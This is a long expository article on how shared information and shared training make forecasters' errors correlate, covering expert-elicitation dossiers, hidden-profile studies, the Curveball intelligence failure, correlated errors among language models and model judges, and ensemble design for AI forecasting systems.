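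If all members share a constant error, the panel's expected squared error is the variance in the table plus the square of that error. Suppose the unbriefed members all overestimate by 1 because of a misconception that the briefing corrects. A panel of ten then has an expected squared error of 1.76 without the briefing and 1.28 with it, and the briefing also helps at all the other panel sizes. For ten members, the briefing reduces expected squared error if the misconception shifts their estimates by just over 0.7 or more, which is about a third of one member's typical error.

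An organiser can test how a briefing affects a panel's accuracy by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the members and asking all of them questions whose answers are known or soon will be. For each half, the organiser calculates the average squared error of a single member (M) and the average product of two different members' errors on the same question (P). The expected squared error of an average of n members is P + (M − P)/n. The organiser can then compare this error for briefed and unbriefed panels of the planned size.

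Detecting the difference of 0.52 between two ten-member panels takes many questions. If errors follow a bell curve and the two halves' errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.42 with 25 questions and 0.21 with 100. None of the 28 panels in Kallen and Cooke's data had more than 48 test quantities.

Briefing only half of the panel may also produce a better forecast. In the worked example, if the two halves' errors were uncorrelated, the average of five briefed and five unbriefed members would have an error variance of 0.62, lower than that of a fully briefed or fully unbriefed panel. This advantage disappears if the correlation between a briefed and an unbriefed member's errors is above about 0.1.

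### Evidence dossiers in formal elicitation

Expert elicitation means asking specialists to estimate quantities that can't be determined from the available data, and several formal protocols exist for it. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) is one of the most detailed manuals. It includes an invented case in which border inspectors find a harmful bacterium in an imported food, and a panel has to estimate how much of it will reach consumers.

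Before the panel meets, a working group collects evidence on the bacterium's growth, the food's acidity, and transport times and temperatures. The organisers also ask officials in the relevant countries for information, ideally with a telephone call to clear up misunderstandings. Every expert then receives a briefing that explains the problem, the basics of probability judgement, and the evidence with its sources. The experts can add anything they think is missing, and the workshop starts with a review of all the evidence.

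EFSA's reason for this review is that people tend to rely on information they came across recently or that made a strong impression, and to overlook the rest. Experts who have just gone through all the evidence can recall all of it equally easily. The briefing is also meant to win the experts' cooperation. A separate step sets the definitions, because experts who understand a quantity differently waste time on disagreements that aren't real. In the invented case, the quantity is the contamination after one randomly chosen journey that began with 100 colony-forming units per gram.

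EFSA took its "Sheffield method" from the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a free set of forms and instructions by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. The University of Sheffield's *Evidence dossier template* gives a similar reason for using a common document, which is to reduce availability bias, the tendency to judge by whatever comes easily to mind. Experts use the template's checklist to mark whether the evidence is clear and whether any key studies are missing, so the organisers can correct the dossier before the workshop. NICE DSU's *TSD 26*, advice for the body that assesses medical treatments in England, also includes a dossier in a protocol adapted from SHELF for estimating how long patients will survive.

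These reasons concern the quality of each expert's judgement and don't address the correlation between experts' errors. If a dossier omits an important study, the remaining evidence becomes equally easy for everyone to recall. The request for missing evidence is therefore the most valuable safeguard in these procedures, because it gives the organisers several chances to find an error or gap before it affects the whole panel. It works only if at least one expert notices and reports the problem.

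The protocols differ much more in how they handle contact between experts. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation (EKE)* (Sahlin, Álvarez Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) describes three of the methods below. The fourth, the IDEA protocol, is named for its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

| Method | Contact between experts | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheffield | Discussion after private first estimates | The group agrees on one probability distribution |
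| IDEA | Discussion after private first estimates | A formula combines private second estimates |
| Delphi | Anonymous feedback on earlier answers | An equally weighted combination of the last answers |
| Cooke | Training and briefing only | A combination weighted by accuracy on test questions |

Cooke's method is the strictest, but it still allows experts to receive the same briefing, which can lead them to make the same error. The IDEA protocol allows experts to look for evidence themselves before their first estimate. This should make their information more varied than if they all read a single dossier, although organisers can also give everyone the same material.

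There is little evidence on how common briefings affect the correlation between experts' errors. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that Cooke's method, IDEA and SHELF all require private first estimates, and that discussion has the disadvantage of making experts' judgements dependent. Some practitioners think the benefits of discussion outweigh this, but evidence on the trade-off is scarce. Hanea and colleagues include "How much interaction leads to too much dependence?" in their list of the field's open questions, but the list doesn't mention the contents of the briefing. They report that current advice is to use 4 to 10 experts. In the worked example, panels of that size do better without the briefing, but nobody has measured whether real briefings have the effects assumed there.

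### Panels that discussed the same material

A 2019 workshop in the Netherlands shows how much discussion can add when everyone has the same material (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023, *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*). The 25 participants, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, judged whether 25 published findings had replicated, meaning that a repeat of the study had found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Everyone saw the same summary of each finding, with its key statistics, the paper's abstract and a link to the full text.

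Participants worked in five groups of five under the IDEA protocol. For each finding, they spent about 15 minutes reading and making a private estimate. They then saw the other members' anonymous estimates and reasons, discussed them face to face for about 15 more minutes, and made a second private estimate.

The average participant's Brier score fell by 0.03 after discussion (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.04), a substantial improvement given that first-round scores ranged from 0.127 to 0.251. Twenty of the 25 participants became more accurate. Of the 625 individual estimates, 254 improved, 121 got worse and 250 didn't change.

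As in the Zurich experiment, some of this improvement could come from members' estimates moving closer together, but the average forecast must also have improved. Wintle and colleagues report that the estimates that got better moved 13 percentage points towards the right answer on average, and those that got worse moved 11 points away from it. Across all 625 estimates, the net movement was about 3 points towards the right answer. If the estimates had only moved closer together around an unchanged average, there would have been no net movement. Participants may have corrected one another's misreadings, or they may have become more confident on learning that others agreed, which would also have helped because most of the averages were already on the right side of 50%.

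Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) report in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* that the average forecast from the same workshop was on the right side of 50% for 21 of the 25 findings (84%). Earlier surveys and prediction markets on replication had achieved between 61% and 86%. If you picked one finding that replicated and one that didn't, the average forecast would have been higher for the first 94% of the time. Fraser and colleagues urge caution because the participants knew the field unusually well and some may have known the results, which were already public. The organisers had asked anyone confident of an outcome to stay out of the discussion of that finding.

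The workshop can't show how the shared briefing affected the participants' errors, because every group received it. The briefing was the same before and after discussion, so the improvement reflects only the effect of the discussion.

Another analysis gives indirect evidence of how much the participants' information overlapped. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared 21 ways of combining the second estimates. The simple average was among the worst and an extremized average was among the best. Extremizing compensates for information that participants don't share, so perhaps these participants still knew different things after reading and discussing the same papers, or perhaps each was too cautious. The researchers chose the amount of extremizing that worked best on these findings, so its advantage would probably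 be smaller on new ones.

### What groups fail to discuss

Discussion should help most when members know different things, but groups are often poor at sharing what only some members know. Stasser and Titus (1985) demonstrated this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* with groups of four students choosing the best of three candidates for student president. The problem was a hidden profile, in which the information known to everyone favours a worse option and the best option is apparent only when members combine what each of them knows.

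Suppose a panel of four is comparing candidate A, who has eight merits, with candidate B, who has four. Each member reads about all four of B's merits but only two of A's, and no two members read about any of the same merits of A. B looks better to every member, by four merits to two. If they listed everything they knew, they would see that A is better, by eight to four.

When every member had read the full profiles, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. Only 18% did when the same information was split among the members as a hidden profile, although each group still had all the information it needed. Discussion helped little in one version, where about a quarter of the members preferred the best candidate beforehand and about a quarter of the groups chose that candidate afterward.

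Part of the explanation is simple probability. Suppose each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact known to only one member comes up 30% of the time. A fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), because it is left out only if all of them fail to mention it. In a group of ten, a fact known to everyone would come up 97% of the time, but a fact known to one member would still come up 30% of the time.

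Panel members also judge new facts in light of their existing preferences. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave individuals the full information after they had formed a preference from part of it, and many still failed to find the best option. Having members share all their information may therefore not be enough if they have already formed a preference.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the information that all members had than of the information that only some had, a difference of about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile, in which members had to pool their unique information to identify the best option, were eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that brought up more of their members'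 unique information made better decisions. Talking face to face or through a computer made little difference.

These experiments provide some of the best evidence for a common briefing, although they are often taken as a warning about shared information. The most successful groups were the ones in which everyone had read everything. If an organiser can collect the experts' private knowledge beforehand and put it in the dossier, as EFSA recommends, the panel will be more like those groups. A dossier that contains only what the organiser already knew could have the opposite effect, because it gives the panel more common facts to discuss and leaves the private ones unshared.

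The experiments exaggerate the danger for ordinary panels because the researchers chose the common facts to mislead. In most real cases, the shared facts probably point the right way. Each member of the groups with full information had also read more, which gave those groups an advantage beyond sharing the same information.

### Circular reporting and the Curveball case

Shared information is most dangerous when nobody realises it is shared. Circular reporting occurs when several reports seem to come from separate sources but all trace back to the same one. In the strictest sense of the term, an organisation's own claim comes back to it in someone else's report and seems to confirm the original.

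Repetition like this can create much false confidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a weapons factory exists, and then receives a report that is four times as likely if the factory exists as if it doesn't. The probability should rise to 80%. Four independent reports of the same quality would raise it to 99.6%, but four that repeat one person's account should leave it at 80%.

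In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that wrongly concluded Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. The Robb-Silberman commission, a presidential commission that investigated the failure, found in 2005 that the claim rested almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany code-named Curveball.

German intelligence officers questioned Curveball and passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001. Analysts elsewhere in the government used these reports, and their assessments agreed with one another. The commission criticised the daily intelligence briefs for senior officials, whose repeated headlines gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources.

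Some of the apparent corroboration was worthless. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that four human sources had described the mobile factories. Curveball was the main one. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already judged another of the four to be a fabricator in May 2002, but it hadn't withdrawn his report, which was used in the joint estimate.

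Independent evidence conflicted with Curveball's account. Satellite images showed a wall at one site where he had said trucks drove in and out. Analysts suggested that the wall might be a temporary structure, put up to deceive them. CIA officers didn't question Curveball themselves until March 2004, a year after the invasion, and the agency soon concluded that he had invented his story.

The Curveball case was mainly a failure to check one source, and better averaging of the analysts' judgements would not have prevented it. But it shows why a dossier should state each item's original source as well as the document it appeared in. Readers who can see that five items have the same origin can treat them as one. This is harder with secret intelligence, because agencies conceal their sources' identities even from many of their own analysts.

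### Experiments that vary the briefing

Hardly any studies randomly assign forecasters to get a briefing or not, then measure both their individual accuracy and the correlation between their errors. The few that come close each vary something slightly different.

The most relevant study is a field experiment that Da and Huang ran with Estimize, the company earnings website mentioned earlier. The consensus there was less accurate when users had viewed more public information, but this could have been because different kinds of people chose to view it. Da and Huang therefore restricted what users could see for randomly selected stocks and users. The consensus was more accurate when users forecast without the public information, and Estimize later changed its site so that users saw other people's estimates only after submitting their own. The accuracy result matches the worked example for large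 panels. But the hidden information consisted largely of other people's forecasts, so the experiment tested the influence of other forecasters more than the effect of a background document.

An experiment in the Good Judgment Project suggests that shared briefings can also make forecasts more accurate. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that forecasters randomly assigned a training module of less than an hour had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained forecasters in each of four years. The module taught forecasting methods, such as starting from base rates and watching for common biases, so it may have reduced errors that untrained forecasters shared. Because it contained no facts about the events, it was unlikely to mislead everyone about a particular question.

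In a more recent experiment, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues randomly assigned 991 people to different AI assistants. People in each group could consult the same assistant while answering six forecasting questions. Those with either of two stronger assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker one that gave no numerical predictions, even though one of the stronger assistants had instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The researchers also checked whether the assistants made the crowd's combined forecast worse by making people's answers more alike, and found no consistent evidence that they did. However, with only six questions, the experiment could easily have missed even a large change in the correlation between people's errors.

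## Errors that language models share before they read a briefing

Two language models can make the same mistake without reading the same briefing, because they learned from much of the same text. Suppose newspapers reported for years that a carmaker's deliveries jump every spring, but the pattern ended recently. If three companies trained models on those articles, all three may forecast too many deliveries next spring, even without a briefing or search results.

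Much of the text used in models' initial training comes from the public internet, so competing models pick up many of the same facts and misconceptions. Later training rewards answers that people prefer, which can give separate models the same habits, perhaps including the pull towards 50% that Alur and colleagues found. Developers also often modify an existing model instead of starting again, so some models are based on the same earlier model. Researchers have measured the similarity of models' errors much more thoroughly than they have traced those errors to any of these causes.

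### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs of models matched 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

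The chance level assumes that models are equally likely to choose each wrong option. Suppose instead that 70% of wrong answers to a four-option question go to one option, 20% to another and 10% to the last. Two models that err independently would then choose the same wrong option in 54% of the cases where both err (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Some of the agreement that Kim and colleagues found could therefore come from the way people write multiple-choice questions.

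Comparing different pairs of models on the same questions avoids this problem. In the larger dataset, models from the same company matched about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. Two Meta models that apparently share a language component matched 97% of the time. But a shared company or architecture can't be the main explanation, since pairs with neither in common still matched about 40% of the time.

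More accurate models also agreed more when wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. They may be converging on the same understanding of the world, including its mistakes. They may also get only the trickiest questions wrong, such as those with one very tempting wrong option. If the answer key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the true answer and both be marked wrong.

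This finding doesn't mean that better models make worse ensembles. Suppose two strong models are both wrong on 8% of questions and give the same wrong answer on three-quarters of those, while two weak models are both wrong on 25% and give the same wrong answer on 45% of those. The strong pair then shares a wrong answer on 6% of all questions, and the weak pair on about 11%.

### Estimates of known quantities

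Errors on forecasting questions correlate partly because the events are unpredictable, but estimates of settled facts don't have this problem. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 open models for 529 quantities that people can normally only estimate roughly. They gave the models no documents and measured errors in powers of ten.

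For each question, Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged each model's error over hundreds of attempts. These averages correlated at 0.83 between different models. All 15 models tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones. After removing this tendency and limiting the influence of extreme values, the researchers still found correlations of 0.60 to 0.69.

Two answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. By the formula for the effective number, thirty answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models to about 1.7. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% relative to single-model teams, but no mixture did better than the most accurate model.

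Fortuna and Bertalanič couldn't identify the cause of the models' shared errors. An audit suggested that about 5% of the answer key might be wrong, but removing those questions changed the shared errors only slightly. Most of the models were small, so the figures may not hold for the systems that now compete with professional forecasters.

### Panels of model judges

Developers often use several models as judges, to grade other models' answers or check whether claims are true. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer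 than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two other sets the best judge was more accurate than the majority vote.

Human annotators did much better on this measure, with effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8. But the test favoured them, because Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. A misreading shared by most people would therefore count as correct, while one shared by most models would count as an error for all of them. The comparison shows that models depart from the human majority together, but not that they share more mistakes than people do.

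Mixing model families reduces the correlation. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products in online shops, the errors of 21 judge configurations correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. The 21 configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed each of its members.

Lower correlation helps less if the new judge is also less accurate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate these two effects. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors correlate at r, the fraction of false claims that both accept is

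p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two judges from the same family each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors correlate at 0.36. They will both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Replacing one of them with an equally accurate judge from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, would lower this to 8.2%. If the replacement accepts 25% of false claims, the figure is 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit.

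Gorbett and colleagues found something similar in 15 open models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the fraction of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, and that fraction rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

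### Three models on 568 forecasting questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Their pairwise error correlations were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77. By the formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro gives 1.3).

These questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025, so the models might have learned some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, so leaked outcomes don't seem to explain the correlation.

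The models' common training is only one possible source of the 0.77. All three models received the same prompt, with the question's title and a background description, so they shared a short briefing. If a description left out something important or made an event sound likely, it could have misled all three. Spiro didn't vary the descriptions between models, which would have helped separate the two influences.

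The correlation of 0.77 also reflects the unpredictability of the events, and the Metaculus crowd's accuracy gives a rough limit on that part. The models' errors had an average variance of about 0.16, so the part common to any two models was about 0.125. The crowd's Brier score on these questions was 0.084, and unpredictability alone is very unlikely to have contributed more than that. This leaves at least 0.04, or about a quarter of the models' error variance, for mistakes that the models shared and the crowd could have avoided. Some of those mistakes probably came from ignorance of recent news, because the models had no search tool.

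All three models also overestimated the chance of a Yes by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation doesn't capture this shared bias.

Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, citing a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick. The figures are comparable only if they use the same measure on similar questions, which seems unlikely. Ignoring shared bias, a large crowd's Brier score is roughly the correlation between its members' errors multiplied by one member's error variance. With a crowd score of 0.084, a correlation of 0.3 would imply that a typical member scored about 0.28, which is worse than always answering 50%. A correlation of 0.6 would imply a more believable 0.14. The economists' errors in the Philadelphia survey correlated at 0.58 to 0.84, so high correlations aren't unique to language models.

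Models that nearly always give the same answer will have highly correlated errors, whatever their reasons. *Unanimously Bullish* reports a correlation of 0.96 between three models' errors in daily calls to buy or sell large US stocks, which makes them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. When all three made a call on the same stock, they all chose Buy at least 95% of the time. If the stock then fell, all three were wrong. The correlation is a fair measure of how little a vote among them adds, but it can't show whether they reasoned alike.

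### Have human crowds taken over the models' errors?

If forecasters consult the same few models, the models' errors could spread to human crowds. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast from February 2023 onwards.

The crowd tended to move towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But it also moved towards what eventually happened, as good forecasters should when news arrives, and the models' forecasts often lay in the same direction. After allowing for this, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved about 2% of the way to the models' forecasts, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to 7%.

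This result can't rule out a modest influence. If the true effect were 2%, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time, and Spiro estimates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, so they may be less likely than most people to defer to a model. None of the three models existed in February 2023, so any forecasters who used AI then must have used earlier ones, whose errors may have been different.

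Another study compared average errors by topic. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch, the models were too optimistic on largely the same topics as the crowd, with a correlation of 0.87. On later questions the correlation was −0.28, whereas copying would have produced a positive one. Spiro suggests that the models had learned these biases from human writing.

That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The correlations are based on only five topics, one with just six later questions, and the change between the two periods was far from significant (p = 0.92). Part of the early resemblance may come from chance events. If unusually few technology questions happened to resolve Yes, the crowd and the models would both appear too optimistic about technology, even if neither had learned from the other.

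### Choosing models for an ensemble

If models' errors were independent, an organiser limited to five forecasts should use the five most accurate models. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove this for true-or-false questions and show that it can fail when errors are correlated. They also show that correlation leaves a minimum error rate that extra models can't reduce. They assume that each answer depends partly on a hidden difficulty common to all models. If every model is right 80% of the time and this shared difficulty accounts for half of the variation in their tendency to err, even an unlimited number of models combined would be wrong on about 12% of questions.

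Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and scored all 101 possible combinations on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. They also measured how much the score would fall if they removed a model and chose the best combination of the rest.

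| Model | Forecasts in the best combination | Points lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuned for forecasting | 2 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | less than 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Grok 4 ranked only third by itself, but it was the hardest model to replace. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave such similar forecasts that either could largely replace the other, but no other model was a good substitute for Grok 4.

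In an invented example, models A and B each have an error variance of 1, and their errors correlate at 0.9. Model C is slightly less accurate, with a variance of 1.1, but its errors correlate at only 0.6 with those of the other two. The average of all three has an error variance of 0.82. Removing A or B raises it to 0.84, but removing C, the least accurate of the three, raises it to 0.95.

Aitchison and colleagues consider the ranking of the models' contributions reliable and the exact sizes only indicative, but the ranking is uncertain too. They picked the best combination using the same 113 questions they scored it on, and they report no confidence intervals. A difference of a point or two could depend on a handful of outcomes.

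Their results also don't separate the effect of the models from the effect of the briefing. They gathered the research for each question beforehand and put the same material in each model's prompt. When GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave similar forecasts, they may have shared beliefs from training, or the same articles may have led both to the same conclusion. Grok may have stood out because it knew different things or weighed the articles differently. If each model had done its own research, the best combination might have been different.

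### When more bots make a worse team

Large ensembles can do worse than small ones, as the FutureEval tournaments show. In summer 2026, the ten best bots came within 0.26 points per question of the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, according to Wilson. On a question that resolves Yes, the larger team's score is equivalent to saying 71% when the professionals say 80%. In the spring, Metaculus found that the top bot scored −4.51 alone and that teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did progressively worse, until the scores levelled off at about 50 bots.

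Metaculus attributes this decline to the lower skill of the bots further down the ranking. This must be a large part of the explanation, because correlation alone can't explain the decline. If all the bots were equally accurate and equally correlated, adding one would never make the average worse, however high the correlation.

But weak bots would do little harm to a large team if their errors were independent. Suppose each of the 264 bots outside the top ten had ten times the error variance of a good bot. If their errors were independent and unbiased, their average would have only about 4% of a good bot's error variance. The weaker bots therefore probably missed in the same direction, perhaps because they overlooked the same news or stayed too close to 50%. More than a third of the bots in the spring tournament were Metaculus's own and used the same prompt and similar searches. To separate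 the effects of skill and correlation, researchers would have to compare teams that match in size and average accuracy but differ in how strongly their members' errors correlate.

### Learned weights and the limits of diversity

An organiser can learn a weight for each model from past questions instead of leaving weak models out. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, did this with 15 models and questions from the prediction market Manifold. He instructed the models to rely on their training and not to search, so they shared little more than the wording of the question. He fitted the weights on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 that had resolved after all the models' training ended.

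A simple average of the 15 forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313 on the test questions. A logistic regression, which gives each model a fixed weight, scored 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264. The regression gave nine of the 15 models negative weights. The size of a model's weight correlated more strongly with the independence of its errors (rank correlation of 0.48) than with its accuracy (−0.08).

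Douven concludes that the method succeeds by exploiting differences between the models' errors. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so most of the improvement over the simple average could have come from pulling overconfident forecasts towards 50%, without using those differences. The regression did more than that, because it ranked true statements above false ones 63% of the time, while the simple average did no better than chance. Still, it beat the simple average on only 46 of the 94 questions, and a rank correlation of 0.48 among 15 models could be a coincidence.

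In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is best to choose the models that differ most from one another, as might be expected if independent errors are valuable. They sorted 25 models into three groups by how similarly they reasoned about 350 general problems, then tried different ways of picking members from each group. They tested the resulting ensembles on two sets of 100 forecasting questions. One set had only yes-or-no questions, and the other, FutureX-Past, also included questions with lists as answers.

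| Ensemble | Yes-or-no questions, correct | FutureX-Past, score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 models | 80% | 0.296 |
| The most typical model of each group (3 models) | 81% | 0.302 |
| The four most dissimilar models of each group (12 models) | 78% | 0.272 |

On FutureX-Past, an ensemble of the 12 most dissimilar models did worse than 947 of 1,000 randomly chosen ensembles of the same size. A model can be unusual because it has information the others lack or because it reasons badly, and selecting only for difference will include both kinds.

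The success of the three typical models is less certain. They beat the full ensemble of 25 by one yes-or-no question, and about one in eight randomly chosen trios did at least as well. When Chetlapalli and colleagues grouped the models by a different method, the typical models got 83% of the yes-or-no questions right but scored only 0.270 on FutureX-Past. Matching the full ensemble with three models is still useful because it cut the cost by about 80%.

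Two models can also give different reasoning for the same wrong forecast. An organiser with enough resolved questions can measure the errors directly and add a model only if it improves the combined forecast on questions that weren't used to choose it. If the models will do their own research in use, they should also do it in the test, because a fixed set of articles can make them look more alike than they are.

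## Shared search results and identical prompts

If a forecasting system searches once and gives the results to every model in an ensemble, a mistake in those results affects every forecast, and running more forecasts from the same results doesn't correct it. The same is true of a mistake in a shared prompt.

### From question to forecast

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tests a forecasting system that follows much the same steps as Halawi and colleagues' system. Given a question such as whether a company will file for a stock listing by March, a model writes five search queries, filters the 20 best-matching articles down to ten or fewer, and summarises each one. It then makes five forecasts from the summaries, and the system takes the median.

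Only the last step is run five times, so a mistake at any earlier step affects all five forecasts, and only mistakes made in the last step can cancel out. If no query mentions the company's auditor, the search may miss an article about the auditor's resignation. The filter may discard a dull regulatory notice that settles the question. A summary may include the chief executive's hopes for a spring listing but leave out the finance director's doubts.

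In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured how much the evidence matters by saving search results for 150 open prediction-market questions in September 2026 and later giving the same results to four models. For the last forecast before each event, the average of the four models had a Brier score of 0.219, compared with 0.217 for the best single model and 0.176 for the market price.

Tao and colleagues then examined the 111 cases in which the models trailed the market most, and used a model given the outcomes to judge what had gone wrong. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public facts missing from the search results as to misreading. Usually another search service had returned the missing fact, or no query had covered it. The ratio is rough, because a model given the outcome can easily overrate a fact that pointed to it.

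Models can also misread the same evidence in the same way. Four models forecast whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All four had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, but three still gave probabilities between 43% and 60%, while the market's was 6%. The models also kept notes on a coming interest-rate decision by Norway's central bank. All four sets of notes stressed softer inflation, and the forecast probabilities of a rise drifted down, but the bank raised rates.

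Changing the search service moved one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, whereas the four models differed by only 0.027 when they used the same service. Most of the 0.043 came from one weak service, and the other three scored within 0.006 of one another. About four in five web addresses appeared in the results of only one of the four services, but different pages can contain the same mistake. For a question about an album's first-week sales, every service returned projections of 46,000 or less, but the album sold 61,000.

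### Copies of one report

Search results often contain several copies of one story. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) compared 200,000 English-language news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of the linked pairs they checked were wire stories, syndicated pieces or articles shared between newspapers with the same owner. The true figure is probably higher, because many articles had copies outside the sample.

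They also tested whether models treat copies of a report as confirmation. The four models they tested are now old. Each was given invented reports of false claims about invented people, so it had no other evidence. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one wire story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
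| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The copies strongly affected the two smaller models, Llama and phi4, and the note made no significant difference to either. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected in response to the note. Three copies of a report provide no more evidence than one, so the model's acceptance rate should have returned to about 64%, but it accepted none of the claims. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the copies did not help them tell the two apart.

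If an ensemble shares its search results, every forecast may overcount the same story, as intelligence analysts did with Curveball's. One remedy is to show the model only one report from each group of copies. In a simulated news stream, this reduced acceptance of copied false claims by 10 to 24 percentage points and of true ones by at most 4.2 points. However, the text-matching software that Metales and colleagues used recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded.

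Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, look for shared causes instead of shared text. Their agent starts with a base probability and multiplies the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence. Suppose the company has a 20% chance of filing by March, which is odds of 1 to 4. One article reports that it has hired a bank, and another that it is reorganising its accounts. Either article alone would double the odds, so counting both gives even odds, or 50%. But if both steps follow from a single decision to explore a listing, the second article may add almost nothing, and the probability should be closer to the 33% that one article gives.

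The agent merges factors that share an underlying cause before multiplying. Without this step, its Brier score worsened from 0.0764 to 0.0824, but the test had only 37 questions, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### What repeated forecasts measure

Repeated forecasts from one packet show how much the model's forecasts vary when the packet stays the same, but they are a poor guide to whether the packet is reliable. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made three forecasts from each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance was between responses, and about 4% was between repeated forecasts from the same response. The three forecasts would probably have agreed just as closely if the response had contained an error.

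Suppose a model's forecasts from one packet typically vary by 4 percentage points around their own average, and that this average is typically off by 12 points because of what the search happened to find. The average of ten forecasts then depends heavily on how many searches there were:

| Source of the ten forecasts | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|
| One packet | 12.1 points |
| Ten packets whose errors correlate at 0.5 | 9.0 points |
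| Ten packets with independent errors | 4.0 points |

An organiser who estimated the error from the spread of the ten forecasts from one packet would get about 1.3 points, which is far too small, as with the five analysts' estimates. To see how much the packet matters, the organiser has to repeat the whole search, with new queries or another search service, and check how far the average forecast moves. Repeating the search still wouldn't reveal an error that every search returns, as with the album.

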